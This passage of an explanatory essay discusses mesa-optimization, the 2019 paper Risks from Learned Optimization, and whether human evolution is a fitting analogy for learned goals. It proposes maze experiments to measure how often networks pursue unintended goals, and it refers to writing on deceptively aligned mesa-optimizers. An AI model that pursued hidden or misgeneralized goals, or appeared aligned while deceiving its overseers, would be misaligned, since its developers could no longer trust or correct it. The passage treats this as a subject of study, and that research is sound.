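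Behavior alone would not show whether a system is an optimizer, because the 2019 definition concerns the system's internal workings. Humans are no clearer a case than neural networks, since nobody has located an objective function in a brain either. Networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers can record everything that happens inside a network, erase part of it and run it again, as they did with the Sokoban network.

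Researchers can also repeat the training to measure how often a gap occurs, which they can't do with human evolution. For example, they could train 100 networks in mazes with red doors, starting each from different random weights, and then test them in mazes with blue doors and some red objects. If 30 of the networks headed for the red objects, the researchers could estimate the rate for that setup at 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points. They could then vary the training mazes to see what changes the rate.

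Humans may be a better guide to how a model represents its goals than to what those goals will be. In the comments on the forum series, a reader asked whether mesa-optimizers would represent their objectives as explicitly as humans do. Someone replied that humans are "fairly weird", because evolution selected them for an objective that people are unlikely to choose for an AI. But the same person expected models to represent their objectives much as humans do if progress came mainly from larger models and more computing power, and more explicitly if it came from designs with a separate part for each role. Larger models and more computing power have since driven much of the progress.

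### Evolution in explanations of the idea

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) explains base and mesa-optimizers with a neural network, then brings in evolution as an example from "a different domain". Scott Alexander's April 2022 explainer, *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, takes the paper as its main source but reverses this order, turning to evolution and the fitness of animals right after explaining the prefix "mesa". The LessWrong wiki entry also uses humans as an example.

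The paper's authors introduce it without referring to biology. The overview of the forum series posted by evhub describes a learned model "such as a neural network" and mentions no organisms. On AXRP, Hubinger summarized the paper in terms of models and training and used mazes as an illustration. It was Filan who brought up humans and evolution.

Evolution is a real process, and readers who know nothing about machine learning can compare their own desires with genetic fitness. But the example may encourage them to picture a model as a creature with appetites, the kind of connotation Hubinger and colleagues hoped to avoid. The maze example fits the definitions much better, but Hubinger presented it as a thought experiment, so it can explain the idea without showing that what it describes ever happens.

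Some other arguments about AI risk depend much more on evolution. According to *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, most of Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AIs will acquire aggressive, inscrutable values is an analogy between deep learning and natural selection. If that description is fair, his argument would lose most of its support without evolution, while the 2019 paper would lose a vivid illustration and its only concrete case of pre-computation. The differences between evolution and gradient descent could therefore be a serious problem for his argument but a minor one for the paper, although both start from the observation that people do not want what natural selection favored.
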